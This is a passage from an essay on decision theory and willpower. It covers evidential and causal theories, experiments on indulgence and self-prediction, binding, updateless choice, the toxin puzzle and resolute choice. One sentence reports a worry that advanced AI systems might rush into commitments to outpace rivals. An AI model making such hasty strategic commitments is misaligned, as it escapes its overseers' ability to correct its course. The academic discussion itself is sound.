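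Khan and Dhar think that people expect to behave well next time and so feel less guilty about indulging now. To test this, they asked some women which type of magazine they would choose the following week. Two thirds predicted a highbrow one, but in a comparable group only 36 per cent chose one when the week came. In the first cookie experiment, the women who expected the same choice again anticipated less guilt from eating the cookie than the other women did (3.2 compared with 4.6 on a seven-point scale). When the later choice was between films instead of snacks, indulgence didn't rise significantly.

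The second cookie experiment resembles Monterosso's problem, in which an angel tells a smoker what she will do in future. Khan and Dhar told some women which snack they would receive next week, whatever they chose now. The cookie was chosen now by 90 per cent of those who would receive yogurt next week, but by only 42.5 per cent of those who would receive a cookie. Ainslie's lecture audiences thought that a fixed future, good or bad, took away the smoker's incentive to abstain, but these women seemed to treat only a good future as an excuse to indulge.

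But the comparison is inexact, because a snack that an experimenter hands out isn't a later choice. The women may also have wanted one healthy snack and one treat. Khan and Dhar reject this explanation because the 42.5 per cent was not significantly below the 47.5 per cent who took the cookie when the choice stood alone. But with about 40 women in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

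### How both results can hold

The two sets of experiments used different baselines. To test the suggestion, Kirby and Guastello told only one of two groups of students that their present choice was a sign of their later ones. Both groups expected to choose again. Khan and Dhar compared people who knew about a later choice with people who didn't.

In a further experiment, Khan and Dhar made both comparisons, borrowing Kirby and Guastello's suggestion. There were about 30 people in each group:

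| What participants knew | Took the cookie instead of the yogurt |
|---|---|
| Only about the present choice | 47% |
| That they would have the same choice next week | 90% |
| The same, and that today's choice was the best sign of next week's | 53% |

The suggestion sharply reduced indulgence, in line with Kirby and Guastello's result, but only to about the level among people who hadn't been told about next week's choice. So it may have worked mainly by taking away an excuse to indulge. It doesn't appear to have given people any reason for restraint that they lacked when the choice stood alone.

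The evidential gap helps to explain why. Someone who is confident of choosing yogurt next week whatever she eats today has a gap near zero, so the later choice gives her no reason to choose yogurt now. A zero gap doesn't by itself make the cookie more attractive than it would be in a single choice, so something else must, such as the relief from guilt that Khan and Dhar describe. The suggestion makes next week's yogurt seem to depend on today's choice, so she can no longer count on it to excuse the cookie.

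One later snack is also a small stake compared with years of smoking. Khan and Dhar acknowledge that people may naturally see present choices as predictive of later ones where addiction or habit is involved. If so, a smoker might respond to the prospect of later choices more like Kirby and Guastello's students, and a traveller choosing a hotel breakfast more like Khan and Dhar's participants.

### An evidential gap from real choices

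Khan and Dhar's magazine experiment recorded each woman's choices in two successive weeks, so we can calculate an actual evidential gap from their percentages. One group of 30 women didn't know in the first week that there would be a second choice, and another group of 30 did.

| | Highbrow in week 2 after highbrow in week 1 | Highbrow in week 2 after lowbrow in week 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't know of a second choice | 6 of 14 (43%) | 12 of 16 (75%) | −0.32 |
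| Knew of a second choice | 4 of 5 (80%) | 10 of 25 (40%) | +0.40 |

In the group that didn't know, people who made a good choice in the first week were less likely to make one in the second. Under EDT, an agent with this pattern would have an extra reason to take the lowbrow magazine now. In the group that did know, people who chose well in the first week were more likely to do so again.

These numbers are far too small to support a general conclusion. Only five women in the second group began with a highbrow magazine, and if one more of them had switched, the gap would have been 0.20. But the results show why an experimenter can't assume that similar choices go together. People often like variety, and someone who has spent a week reading *The Economist* may want a gossip magazine next.

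Neither figure would be right for an individual to use. A gap calculated across a group partly reflects long-standing differences in taste, and a woman who already knows what she likes to read would learn less from her own choice than a stranger would learn from it. The first choice may also have caused part of the gap, since the women could remember the first magazine when they chose the second.

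### Acting for the sake of a sign

Psychologists have also studied acts that can't influence what they indicate. George Quattrone and Amos Tversky (1984) asked 38 students to keep an arm in painfully cold water for as long as they could bear, then to exercise, and then to try the water again. Before the second attempt, the students heard that there are two types of heart, one healthier than the other. Some heard that people with the healthier type tolerate the cold longer after exercise, and others heard that they tolerate it for less time. Holding an arm in water can't change a person's heart type, yet 27 of the 38 students changed how long they tolerated the cold in the direction that indicated good health.

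Only nine students said they had tried to change how long they kept their arm in the water. Two of those nine concluded they had the healthier type of heart, compared with 20 of the other 29. The tickle defence would predict something like this. A student who knows she kept her arm in the water to get a good result can explain the result without supposing that her heart is healthy, so it reassures her only if she doesn't notice her motive. Some of the change may have occurred simply because students who expected the cold to be more bearable after exercise did find it so.

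Eldar Shafir and Tversky (1992) gave students a version of Newcomb's problem with small sums. One box held $20, and the other held either $250 or nothing, depending on which choice a computer program had predicted from the student's earlier answers. About 65 per cent took only the uncertain box, a result Ainslie cites in defence of his theory.

They also had students play prisoner's dilemmas against one another. When players learned that the other person had defected, 3 per cent cooperated, and when they learned that the other had cooperated, 16 per cent did. When they didn't know, 37 per cent cooperated. Players might behave this way if they treated their own move as evidence of the other's, because that evidence is useless once they know what the other has done. But they may instead have failed to think through the two possibilities separately, or have hoped for mutual cooperation without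 inferring anything about the other's move. And even if most people do choose acts because they are evidence of good outcomes, a causal decision theorist can reply that most people are making a mistake.

To study how cooperation breaks down, Monterosso and colleagues (2002) gave players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma false reports of their partners' moves. According to Ainslie, a false report of defection disrupted a run of cooperation more, and for longer, than a false report of cooperation disrupted a run of defection. He sees a parallel with willpower, where one lapse can do more damage than one success repairs.

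The experiment shows that this asymmetry occurs between people, but it is weaker evidence for the same asymmetry between a person's successive selves. A player who thinks that her partner has cheated may be angry or want to punish him, whereas on Ainslie's own account a later self has no reason to punish an earlier one. The link between moves was also causal, because each player responded to what she believed the other had just done.

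### A correlation with every causal path removed

None of these experiments isolates a person's response to a purely evidential link between her present choice and her later ones. In the cold-water study and in Newcomb's problem, what participants did was evidence of something they couldn't influence, but that was a type of heart or a computer's forecast, not a later choice. In the experiments on series of choices, the later choices were the participants' own, but participants could remember their earlier choices, which could therefore have influenced the later ones.

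An experiment that did so would have to put participants in the position of the smoker who wakes with no memory of today's choice and finds nothing else changed by it. They would have to know this in advance and still believe that their first choice was a sign of the second. The experimenter could then compare them with people who faced the same first choice but knew that a coin toss would make the second one for them. If the first group waited more often, the difference might still come merely from thinking about the second choice, as it did for Khan and Dhar's participants. The experiment would therefore need a third group that expected a free second choice but had good reason to think that the first was no guide to it.

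Ainslie doubts that controlled experiments can do more than "nibble at the edges" of self-prediction, because a person's choices and her expectations of herself keep changing each other. Removing her memory of the first choice would stop it from affecting later ones through her confidence, but her expectations and her leaning could still change each other while she was making that first choice. The experimenter would still have to find out how strong a sign of her later choices she took the first one to be when she made it, and asking her might change the answer.

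## Choosing a whole policy or binding oneself in advance

The evidence that a present act gives about later ones may be weak or hard to measure, and it disappears when the agent already knows what she will do. She can avoid relying on it by settling all her later choices now. She might bind herself by making it impossible to choose differently later. Or she might work out now which policy looks best and follow it later, although she would still be free not to.

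### An apple with infinitely many pieces

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, describe puzzles in which an agent would gain a great deal by binding herself. In one of them, Satan cuts an apple in half, cuts the remaining half in half, and continues without end. He offers Eve the first piece after a minute, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so he has offered her every piece by the end of two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, which makes the whole apple worth 1. But if she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from the Garden of Eden, a loss she values at 10.

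Eve assumes that taking one piece neither influences nor indicates what she does about the others. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she will lose her place whether or not she takes this one. If she takes only finitely many, one more will not make her lose it. Either way, she does better by taking the piece, under both CDT and EDT. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so she takes them all and ends with 1 − 10 = −9, whereas she would have ended with 0 if she had refused them all.

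If there were 1,000 pieces and she would be expelled only for taking all of them, she could avoid expulsion by reasoning backwards. She would refuse the last piece if she had taken the other 999, so she could safely take those. She cannot reason this way when the pieces are endless, because there is no last piece to start from.

An ordinary correlation between her choices wouldn't save Eve either. In the two-type model, a payer makes the sacrifice nine times in ten, so she still takes one piece in ten, which is infinitely many. Eve is therefore certain to be expelled whichever type she is. EDT would favor refusing a piece only if refusing were evidence that she will at some point stop taking pieces for good.

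If Eve can bind herself, the problem is easy. She can commit to taking exactly the first ten pieces, which gives her about 0.999 of the apple and keeps her in the garden. Eleven would be slightly better, and no number is best, so she has to settle for one that is good enough.

Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that an Eve who can't bind herself is unlucky rather than irrational, because "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind". They also argue that Dutch book arguments have no force in infinite cases. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss, and philosophers often treat a willingness to accept one as a sign of irrationality. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* similarly argues that agents in Eve's position are open to money pumps, which are series of trades that steadily drain someone's wealth, even though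 nothing is obviously wrong with their preferences.

The smoker chooses among only finitely many cigarettes, but the defence could apply to her too. If a series of reasonable choices ruins her health, perhaps none of the choices was a mistake and she lacked a means of binding herself.

### Meacham's reply

Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, states the defence as a general principle. If a decision theory has counterintuitive results only for agents who can't bind themselves, those results don't count against the theory. He calls this the Binding Principle and argues that it proves too much.

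One of his examples doesn't involve infinity. In a variant of Death in Damascus, a man stands in the desert halfway between two cities, an hour's walk from each. Death has predicted which city the man will go to and is waiting there. If the man hasn't reached a city in five hours, jackals will eat him, which is worse than meeting Death. If he follows CDT, each time he sets off towards one city he becomes more confident that Death is there and turns round. He knows in advance that he will wander back and forth like this for four hours. If he could bind himself to keep walking in one direction, he would spend those hours in a tavern instead of the desert.

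The principle also changes the argument over whether followers of EDT or CDT end up richer. Meacham takes a baseball example from Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. If she follows EDT, she always bets on the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them pays a dollar more than one on the Yankees and a losing bet costs a dollar less. She expects to lose $7 over the ten games. If she follows CDT, she ignores the announcement, bets on the Yankees and expects to gain $7.

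Causal decision theorists can use this case to answer the complaint that their theory makes people poor in Newcomb's problem. But an evidential bettor who could bind herself would commit to betting on the Yankees before hearing any announcement, so by the Binding Principle her losses don't count against EDT. Binding doesn't always help a follower of CDT. If a predictor filled Newcomb's boxes before she was born, she can't influence the prediction by binding herself, so she still takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. Using the Binding Principle to protect CDT from Satan's apple therefore weakens CDT's defence in Newcomb's problem.

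Meacham rejects the principle. An agent who can bind herself has more options and so faces a different problem, and her success there doesn't excuse a theory that leads her to disaster when she can't bind herself. She would also avoid many disasters if she were omniscient, but nobody thinks this excuses a theory that goes wrong for people who aren't. He accepts that if no rule could save Eve when she can't bind herself, her ruin would not count against the theory. But he thinks a rule could save her, and he proposes one.

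His rule ranks *comprehensive strategies*. A strategy of this kind assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face, where a problem consists of her beliefs, her values and her available acts at the time. The score of a strategy s is

CoEU(s) = Σ P₀(w : s) × U₀(w)

The sum covers all possible worlds w. U₀ is the agent's initial utility function, and P₀(w : s) is her initial probability for w, either conditional on her following s or calculated causally. She then performs the act that the best strategy assigns to the problem she faces, which is in effect what she would have bound herself to do. Meacham calls this *committal decision theory*.

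She doesn't need to have made a plan or have an unusually strong will. What she learns still affects what she does, because a strategy can assign different acts to different states of belief. If she learns that it is raining, she can follow a strategy of taking an umbrella when she believes it is raining, but she doesn't use the news to choose a different strategy.

This rule would help the smoker who has a pack in the evening. By her evening values, the best strategy is to keep the pack and abstain in the morning, which is worth 10. By morning she would rather smoke, but if her evening values count as her initial ones, the rule still requires her to abstain.

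Meacham also offers a version that uses the agent's current utilities and her current estimate of her initial probabilities. Eve's values never change, so this version saves her too. But it doesn't help the smoker, because in the morning it ranks strategies by what she wants then.

Even the original version is bad advice for someone who may not follow it. Meacham admits that under it an alcoholic should go to a bar, because her best strategy is to go and not drink, even though she expects to drink. If the smoker has only an even chance of abstaining with the pack in reach, keeping it is worth 6.5 to her and giving it away is worth 8, but under the rule she should still keep it.

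### Updateless choice as a procedure

Updateless choice follows much the same steps. The agent fixes an earlier standpoint, a set of probabilities that still gives some weight to possibilities she has since ruled out. She lists the available policies and scores each one by its average result under those probabilities. When a situation arises, she does what the highest-scoring policy prescribes for it, without recalculating the scores using what she has learned.

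In a single counterfactual mugging, she has two policies to compare, paying if the coin lands heads and refusing. If h is the probability of heads from the standpoint she has fixed, being disposed to pay is worth

−100 × h + 10,000 × (1 − h)

With h at 50 per cent, the expected value of paying is the familiar $4,950. With h at 99 per cent it is $1, and with h at 100 per cent it is −$100. An updateful agent who has seen the coin fall heads sets h at 100 per cent and refuses to pay. The two kinds of agent can agree about the coin, the predictor and the sums, and differ only in the value of h they use.

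The evidential gap doesn't appear in this calculation, because the updateless agent settles every later conditional by choosing the policy.

Going back to yesterday's beliefs, as the procedure requires, changes nothing for the smoker, because she has learned nothing since then. Only the strength of her desire for today's cigarette has changed. In the example with ten later days, smoking today and abstaining afterwards still scores 9 by today's preferences, compared with 8 for abstaining throughout.

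She gets a different answer if she also goes back to yesterday's preferences. Yesterday she saw today's cigarette as no different from the others, so abstaining was worth 0.8 on each of the eleven days. Abstaining throughout then scores 8.8, and making an exception for today scores 8. This gives her a reason to abstain today even if the gap is zero, but only if she should act today on yesterday's preferences. That needs a separate argument from the one about ignoring what she has learned.

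### What an observation changes

A causal graph represents each variable as a point, with arrows from causes to effects. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* adds a point for the mechanism behind each variable. The mechanism behind the agent's act is her *decision rule*, which specifies what she would do after each possible observation. An accurate predictor responds to this rule, so an arrow runs from the rule to the mechanism behind the predictor's forecast.

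We can then write the theories as different calculations on one graph. U is utility, D is the act, O is what the agent observes and M is her decision rule. As before, "do" means setting a variable from outside.

| Version | What the agent maximises | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Psychological twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful EDT | E[U given D, O] | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
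| Updateful CDT | E[U given do(D), O] | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateless EDT | E[U given M] | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | E[U given do(M)] | One box | One box | Defect |

When both boxes are transparent, the predictor fills the larger one if it forecasts that the agent will take only that box on seeing it full. In Newcomb's original problem, her act is evidence about the rule she follows, and so about the forecast and the money. Once she can see the money, her act gives her no further evidence about it, so an agent who follows EDT takes both boxes.

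But the forecast still depends on her rule after she sees the full box. The box is full because the predictor expected her to leave the $1,000 behind, and agents whose rule is to leave it end up far richer on average. An updateful agent may know all this but gives it no weight, because she compares acts only in the situation she has observed.

To act as she would have committed herself to, she has to both evaluate her decision rule instead of her act and stop conditioning on what she sees. If she compares rules but treats the full box as given, she can rank them only by what they prescribe for a full box, and taking both boxes still comes out $1,000 ahead.

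Counterfactual mugging is slightly different because the agent sees the coin, not the forecast. Her paying is still evidence about the forecast, but seeing the coin makes that evidence useless to her.

The last column of the table shows that an updateless agent doesn't automatically count correlations as reasons. Two psychological twins in separate cells have no observations to ignore, so an updateless follower of CDT defects, as an updateful one does. If a smoker today and the same smoker tomorrow are like the twins, ignoring what she has learned won't settle whether she should treat today's choice as evidence about tomorrow's.

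### Why the later self should keep to the policy

An agent who never bound herself can keep her $100 after the coin lands heads. It is hard to see why she should give it up because of a calculation that includes an outcome she knows didn't happen.

Meacham replies that this objection is hard to state without begging the question. Someone might ask why an agent should do what was reasonable by her initial beliefs instead of what is reasonable by her current ones. If "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by her current beliefs, the questioner has assumed that the usual theory is right. If "reasonable" means following committal decision theory, an agent who follows it is already being reasonable. He thinks we should judge the rule by whether it gives intuitively correct advice.

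That is a fair answer to the charge of incoherence, but defenders of many other rules could give it too. Doing whatever would have seemed best on one's tenth birthday is also a coherent rule. Intuitions about cases don't settle much either, since many people find it obvious that the agent should keep her $100. Meacham's rule is best supported in cases like Satan's apple, where Eve learns nothing that should change her mind and can carry out, one choice at a time, any course she could bind herself to.

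Much of the disagreement disappears if the agent can commit herself before the toss, because an updateful agent who expects a mugging will then bind herself to pay. Both sides can agree on this and on which disposition would be good to have. Some of what remains may be a dispute about whether to call paying "rational" or an irrational act that comes from a disposition worth having. But the disagreement also affects what to do. A government whose threat of retaliation has failed to deter an attack has to decide whether to retaliate, even if doing so will now only add to the deaths.

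A puzzle about memory loss is a harder test for the updateful side. On Sunday, Beauty learns that someone will toss a fair coin while she sleeps. She will wake on Monday and, only if the coin lands tails, again on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday. Before going to sleep, she may accept a bet that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. Each time she wakes, she may accept another bet, which loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails.

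The Sunday bet is worth $1.50 on average, so she accepts it. Many philosophers think that when she wakes she should give tails a probability of 2/3, because two of the three possible awakenings occur on tails. If she also follows EDT, she expects to choose the same way each time she wakes, so she counts the $6 twice. The waking bet is then worth (2/3) × 12 − (1/3) × 19, or about $1.67, and she accepts it too. She then loses $2 in total however the coin lands.

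Critics conclude that a follower of EDT shouldn't update her beliefs in this way. A defender can answer that if Beauty can bind herself on Sunday, then under EDT she should accept the Sunday bet and rule out the waking one. If she can't, she wakes with different evidence and acts on the beliefs it supports, which make the waking bet a good one whether or not she accepted the Sunday bet. The certain loss appears only when someone adds up choices she made from two different standpoints. This fits DiGiovanni's view of a later self as a separate decision-maker.

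The defence closely resembles the one that Arntzenius and colleagues give for Eve, and Meacham's reply applies here too. An updateless Beauty judges by Sunday's beliefs, on which the waking bet is worth −$3.50, so she refuses it and keeps her average gain of $1.50. At least one rule therefore avoids the loss without Beauty having to bind herself. The defender has to say that Beauty has no reason on Monday to follow Sunday's verdict. That position is consistent, but the defender can't also claim that Beauty had no way to do better.

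It also seems unreasonable for Beauty to choose her beliefs so that her bets come out well. What she should believe about the coin doesn't appear to depend on whether EDT or CDT is the right theory of choice. If the sure loss is a problem, it looks more like a problem with how she acts on her beliefs than a reason to change them.

### Which starting beliefs to use

Beauty actually had the standpoint of Sunday, but the player in a counterfactual mugging first hears about the game after the coin has landed, so she never knew the rules without also knowing the result. To choose updatelessly, she has to imagine a standpoint in which she knows what she now knows about the predictor but not how the coin landed.

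The construction is stranger if the predictor uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin and asks for money because the digit is odd. An agent who has since calculated the digit would have to give weight to a mathematically impossible situation in which it was even.

Meacham mentions several candidates for the initial beliefs in his rule. They could be the first beliefs the agent ever had, the beliefs a person ought to have before receiving any evidence, or the beliefs with which an ideal subject in her situation would start. A person's actual first beliefs are a poor choice, because someone who grew up in a religion she has since abandoned might end up following a policy designed to please its god. Beliefs that precede all evidence avoid this bias, but they have to give some probability to a vast range of strange worlds, such as the one in which lizards reward updateful agents. Those worlds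 may then influence her choices more than anything she knows about the world she lives in.

She could instead use the beliefs she has when she decides to become updateless. An updateful agent has a straightforward reason to make that change, because it will benefit her in muggings she hasn't yet heard about. She has no comparable reason to use earlier beliefs, since nothing she does now will bring her money from a toss she already knows she lost. But this stopping point may not hold, because years later she might reason that her fifteen-year-old self would have made the same change if she had known about the idea, and ask why she shouldn't act as though she had.

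In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin discuss agents who make commitments before they have thought of everything relevant. They worry that advanced AI systems might rush into commitments to get ahead of rivals, and later become aware of a possibility that would have changed which commitment they wanted to make. They propose that an agent who becomes aware of such a possibility should revise her starting beliefs to include it and evaluate her plan again from there. In one example, Alice realises that a predictor might be what they call Crazy. On their proposal, she should then judge her commitments by the beliefs she ought to have started with, had she been aware of everything she is aware of now.

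This differs from ordinary updating. Suppose the smoker has adopted a policy of avoiding all nicotine and then hears of nicotine patches for the first time. If she is open-minded, she asks which policy she would have chosen had she known about patches, and may decide to allow them. A strong craving this evening doesn't justify a similar review, because she knew when she chose the policy that strong cravings would come.

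In the mugging case, becoming aware of a new possibility can change an agent's policy. An agent who has committed to paying might never have considered the opposite predictor, which rewards people who would refuse. She keeps her policy if, on her revised starting beliefs, that predictor accounts for less than about a third of her encounters, and drops it if the share is higher. Learning that the coin landed heads makes no difference in either case.

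The approach relies on a clear distinction between learning that something is true and becoming aware that it might be true. A tempted person has a motive to blur this distinction. If the smoker says "I never imagined it would be this hard", she presents her craving as a possibility she hadn't considered, and she may not remember exactly what she imagined when she made her policy.

Changing how an updateless agent combines the possible outcomes could also make her pay sometimes but not for ever. Suppose the predictor comes five times, always using the same toss, and the agent starts with $500. On heads, it asks her for $100 each time. On tails, it pays her $10,000 for each time she would have paid on heads. If she maximises her average wealth across the two outcomes, she pays all five times. But she could instead treat her two possible selves as parties to a bargain and maximise the product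 of their final wealth, a rule from John Nash's theory of bargaining.

| Times she pays on heads | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4.2 million |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 6.15 million |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6.1 million |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | 0 |

She pays twice and then stops. This matches the feeling that paying is sensible at first and foolish by the hundredth visit. But the calculation assumes that each self would have nothing without a bargain, when each would actually keep the original $500. Compared with keeping that money, the self who sees heads only loses by paying, so she has no reason to bargain.

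### Cooperation among later selves without commitment

Followers of EDT can sometimes reach a mutually beneficial arrangement with their other possible selves without adopting a policy or striking a bargain, because those selves' choices are correlated. In a two-way mugging, for example, a predictor asks for $100 whichever way a coin lands, and afterwards pays $1,000 if it forecast that the agent would also have paid on the other result.

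Suppose the coin lands heads. Let g be the probability that the agent would have paid on tails given that she pays now, minus the probability that she would have paid on tails given that she refuses now. The expected value of paying, in dollars, is then g × 1,000 − 100, so EDT tells her to pay if g is above 0.1. It will usually be far higher, since the two situations differ only in which side of the coin she sees. The same reasoning applies if the coin lands tails. She therefore ends up $900 richer whichever way it lands, although she made no commitment beforehand and updates on the result. Under CDT, she would refuse in both cases, because the predictor has already made its forecast.

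The ordinary mugging doesn't work like this. The self who sees tails has nothing to give the self who sees heads, so the self who sees heads gains no money from a correlation between their choices. Correlation can therefore replace commitment when both selves gain from the exchange, but committing in advance has further benefits, which may be large. An agent who commits can arrange for one self to make a sacrifice for another who can give nothing in return. She may also influence which of her possible selves come to exist, for example by preventing a change in her values.

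Correlation between a person's selves can also fail to support cooperation when one self can see what another has done. Suppose each self cares only about her own day. Washing up in the evening makes that day worse by 1 unit, but finding a clean kitchen makes the next day better by 3. If she didn't know whether she had washed up last night, washing up tonight would be evidence that she had. EDT would favour washing up if the probability that she had done so last night were higher by more than 1/3 given that she washes up tonight than given that she doesn't. But she saw the kitchen this morning, so she already knows what she did, and tonight's choice gives her no further evidence about it. Under EDT, she therefore leaves the dishes.

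The smoker is in a better position, because she cares today about days she hasn't seen yet. She knows whether she abstained yesterday, but abstaining today can still be evidence that she will abstain on later days. Each later self can do the same for the days that remain. All of them can benefit except those near the end, who have too few later days to make abstaining worthwhile.

If she relies on this correlation, binding herself can have a drawback that is easy to miss. When she gives her pack to the neighbour, abstaining the next morning shows only that she had no cigarettes. Giving the pack away is good evidence that she will do the same on other evenings, but much weaker evidence of what she will do at a party where someone offers her a cigarette.

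## Resolutions, intentions and reasoning as a team of selves

If the smoker could keep her pack overnight and abstain in the morning simply because she had resolved to, she wouldn't need to bind herself, and today's abstention wouldn't have to be evidence of anything. Several philosophers think that having made a plan can itself give a later self a reason to follow it, but they have to explain why the plan should matter to someone who by then would rather do something else.

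### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who offers a person a million dollars to intend to drink a toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If at midnight she intends to drink it the following afternoon, he will pay her in the morning. She doesn't have to drink it to keep the money.

By the afternoon she will either have the million or not, and drinking the toxin will only make her ill. She can work this out at midnight. If she is sure she will have no reason to drink, she will expect not to, and it is hard to see how she can sincerely intend something she expects not to do. The million gives her a reason to have the intention, but not to drink. A promise to pay a friend $2 million if she failed to drink would give her a reason to drink, and she could then form the intention easily.

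Most of Ainslie's lecture audiences say at first that she has no incentive to drink the toxin once she has been paid. When he replies that she then couldn't have intended to drink it, they become raucous and look for other ways to make the intention possible. The actor who signs up for the toboggan run faces a realistic version of the same puzzle, and Ainslie's solution applies to both cases. A person can form the intention if she stakes the credibility of enough of her later intentions on it.

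Some invented figures show how this would work for the toxin. Suppose that a day's illness is as bad for her as losing $10,000, and that carrying out a difficult intention would be worth $5,000 to her on each of N later occasions. If drinking now makes her 20 percentage points more likely to succeed on each occasion, the value of drinking is

−10,000 + N × 0.2 × 5,000

She has a reason to drink if she expects more than ten such occasions. The million isn't part of the sum, but she can earn it because she foresees at midnight that the sum will be positive. This is again willpower based on precedent. Under CDT, the 20 points count only to the extent that drinking causes them, for instance because she would remember backing out.

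Ainslie says that audiences soon accept this solution and stop finding the puzzle difficult, which he takes as confirmation. This is weak evidence, because people may accept a lecturer's explanation without having reasoned that way themselves.

### Two defences of resolute choice

The smoker's decision about her pack differs from the toxin puzzle because her preferences change overnight. In the morning she would rather smoke than abstain, but she would still rather have kept the pack and abstain than have embarrassed herself by giving it away.

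| Outcome | Rank in the evening | Rank in the morning | Rank afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the pack and abstain | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Give the pack away | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Keep the pack and smoke | 3 | 1 | 3 |

A sophisticated chooser gives the pack away, even though at all three times she would prefer to keep it and abstain. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (Thoma 2017) examines the same pattern in someone who wants to watch only one television episode during a coffee break. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen have argued that it can be rational to carry out the plan in such cases.

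Gauthier's argument, applied to the smoker, runs as follows:

1. A person sometimes satisfies her preferences best by deliberating in a way that doesn't always select the act she prefers at the time.
2. An act is rational if and only if the best way of deliberating supports it.
3. The best way of deliberating includes keeping a resolution whenever keeping it leaves her better off than if she had never made one.
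4. Without a resolution, the smoker would have given the pack away, which is worse than abstaining even by her morning preferences.
5. So she should abstain.

Gauthier first developed the argument for promises between people, using an example from David Hume. Two farmers would both gain by helping each other with the harvest, but the one whose field ripens first will have no reason to return the favour once he has been helped. If he deliberates in Gauthier's way, he can sincerely promise to return it, and so gets the help. By the same test, a person who has received the billionaire's million should drink the toxin, since she is better off with the million and a day's illness than with neither.

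McClennen's argument relies on gains to each of her successive selves:

1. Keeping the pack and abstaining is better, by her preferences at every point, than what she would get as a sophisticated chooser.
2. So if she carries out that plan, all her successive selves gain.
3. When a way of choosing benefits everyone who takes part, each participant has a reason to follow it.
4. So her morning self has a reason to carry out the evening's plan.

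The usual objection to both arguments is that only present preferences can justify a present act, so a person has no reason to act on preferences she no longer has. By morning the smoker already has the pack, and smoking can't change that. She may have benefited from being someone who keeps resolutions, but it doesn't follow that she benefits from keeping this one.

### Which preferences set the standard

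Thoma argues that Gauthier's defence of resisting temptation fails even if we should judge ways of deliberating instead of single acts. The farmer's preferences stay the same, so they provide a fixed standard for comparing ways of deliberating, but the smoker's preferences change, and so does the standard. The best way of deliberating by her morning preferences is one that lets her keep the pack and then smoke.

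Gauthier later pointed out that a tempted person often still wants to resist similar temptations in future. The smoker may want this morning's cigarette and still prefer to abstain tomorrow. Thoma replies that the smoker would then do best, by her present preferences, to adopt a rule with an exception for this morning. If Gauthier answers that people who make no exceptions do better in life, the smoker can agree and still want to make this one.

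This objection doesn't apply to the toxin puzzle. The person in that puzzle always prefers the million without the illness to the million with it, and prefers either to having neither the money nor the illness. Gauthier's argument is therefore stronger for drinking the toxin than for resisting the cigarette. That is awkward for anyone who thinks she should obviously resist the cigarette and just as obviously shouldn't drink the toxin.

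Thoma argues against McClennen that the comparison with cooperation fails however we think of the successive selves. If they are separate agents, the morning self never agreed to the plan. She is like a farmer who returns from a break to find that his neighbour has harvested the rest of his field unasked. It might be kind of him to return the favour, but it wouldn't be irrational to refuse. If they are the same agent, she has simply changed her mind. A farmer has no reason to insist on helping a neighbour who now prefers to harvest alone.

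These criticisms assume that acting rationally means serving the preferences over outcomes that one has at the time. Thoma calls this view *preference-based instrumental rationality* and suggests giving it up. On the alternative she favours, preferences summarise a person's underlying desires, and the summary can be wrong. The smoker may care about her health and pleasure exactly as much in the morning as she did in the evening, but form a ranking that gives her health too little weight. Then she should abstain because abstaining serves her desires better, whether or not she had planned to. If her underlying desires have changed, Thoma finds no good instrumental argument for resisting the cigarette.

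So the arguments for resolute choice seem either to fail or to be unnecessary. Thoma allows one exception, for cases where a person's desires don't settle which of two rankings she should have. If she sticks to one of them, she avoids giving the pack away, which is worse than keeping it and abstaining on both.

Thoma's view could also explain why the smoker should decide by yesterday's preferences, which favoured abstaining today. Those preferences would matter because they more accurately describe what she cares about, not because she had them first. Her reason to abstain would then come from today's cigarette alone and wouldn't require an evidential gap.

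### Resolutions that keep a question closed

Richard Holton's theory gives resolutions a more modest role. *Guard against temptation* (Gold, 2021) explains that, for Holton, a resolution is an intention a person forms to overcome contrary inclinations she expects to have later. It helps her because she treats the question as settled. When someone offers the smoker a cigarette, she refuses without weighing up whether to smoke it. Not reconsidering may take effort, which Holton regards as an important part of willpower. It can be rational not to reconsider if this reflects a tendency that is reasonable for her to have.

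An advantage of this account is that the smoker doesn't have to judge that smoking would be better and then act against her judgement. But if she does reopen the question and concludes that smoking would be better, Holton agrees that it is rational for her to change her mind. Otherwise people could create reasons for pointless acts just by resolving to do them. Gold adds that the smoker can easily infer what she would conclude, since she made the resolution because she expected her judgement to shift. It is odd for her to keep the question closed as a matter of rationality when she can already guess the answer.

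### Bratman on governing oneself over time

In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) tries to explain how someone can reconsider her plan and still keep to it. He had earlier rejected the idea that a present choice matters as a precedent, and he starts instead from what plans do. A plan settles questions in advance, raises further questions about how to carry it out, and rules out incompatible options.

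On his view, a person governs herself at a particular time when her *standpoint* guides what she does. Her standpoint consists of the attitudes that settle where she stands on practical questions. To govern herself over time, she must govern herself at each stage of a planned activity, and her intentions at the different stages must fit together. Ulysses manages his conduct by having himself tied to the mast, but he isn't governing himself while the sirens sing.

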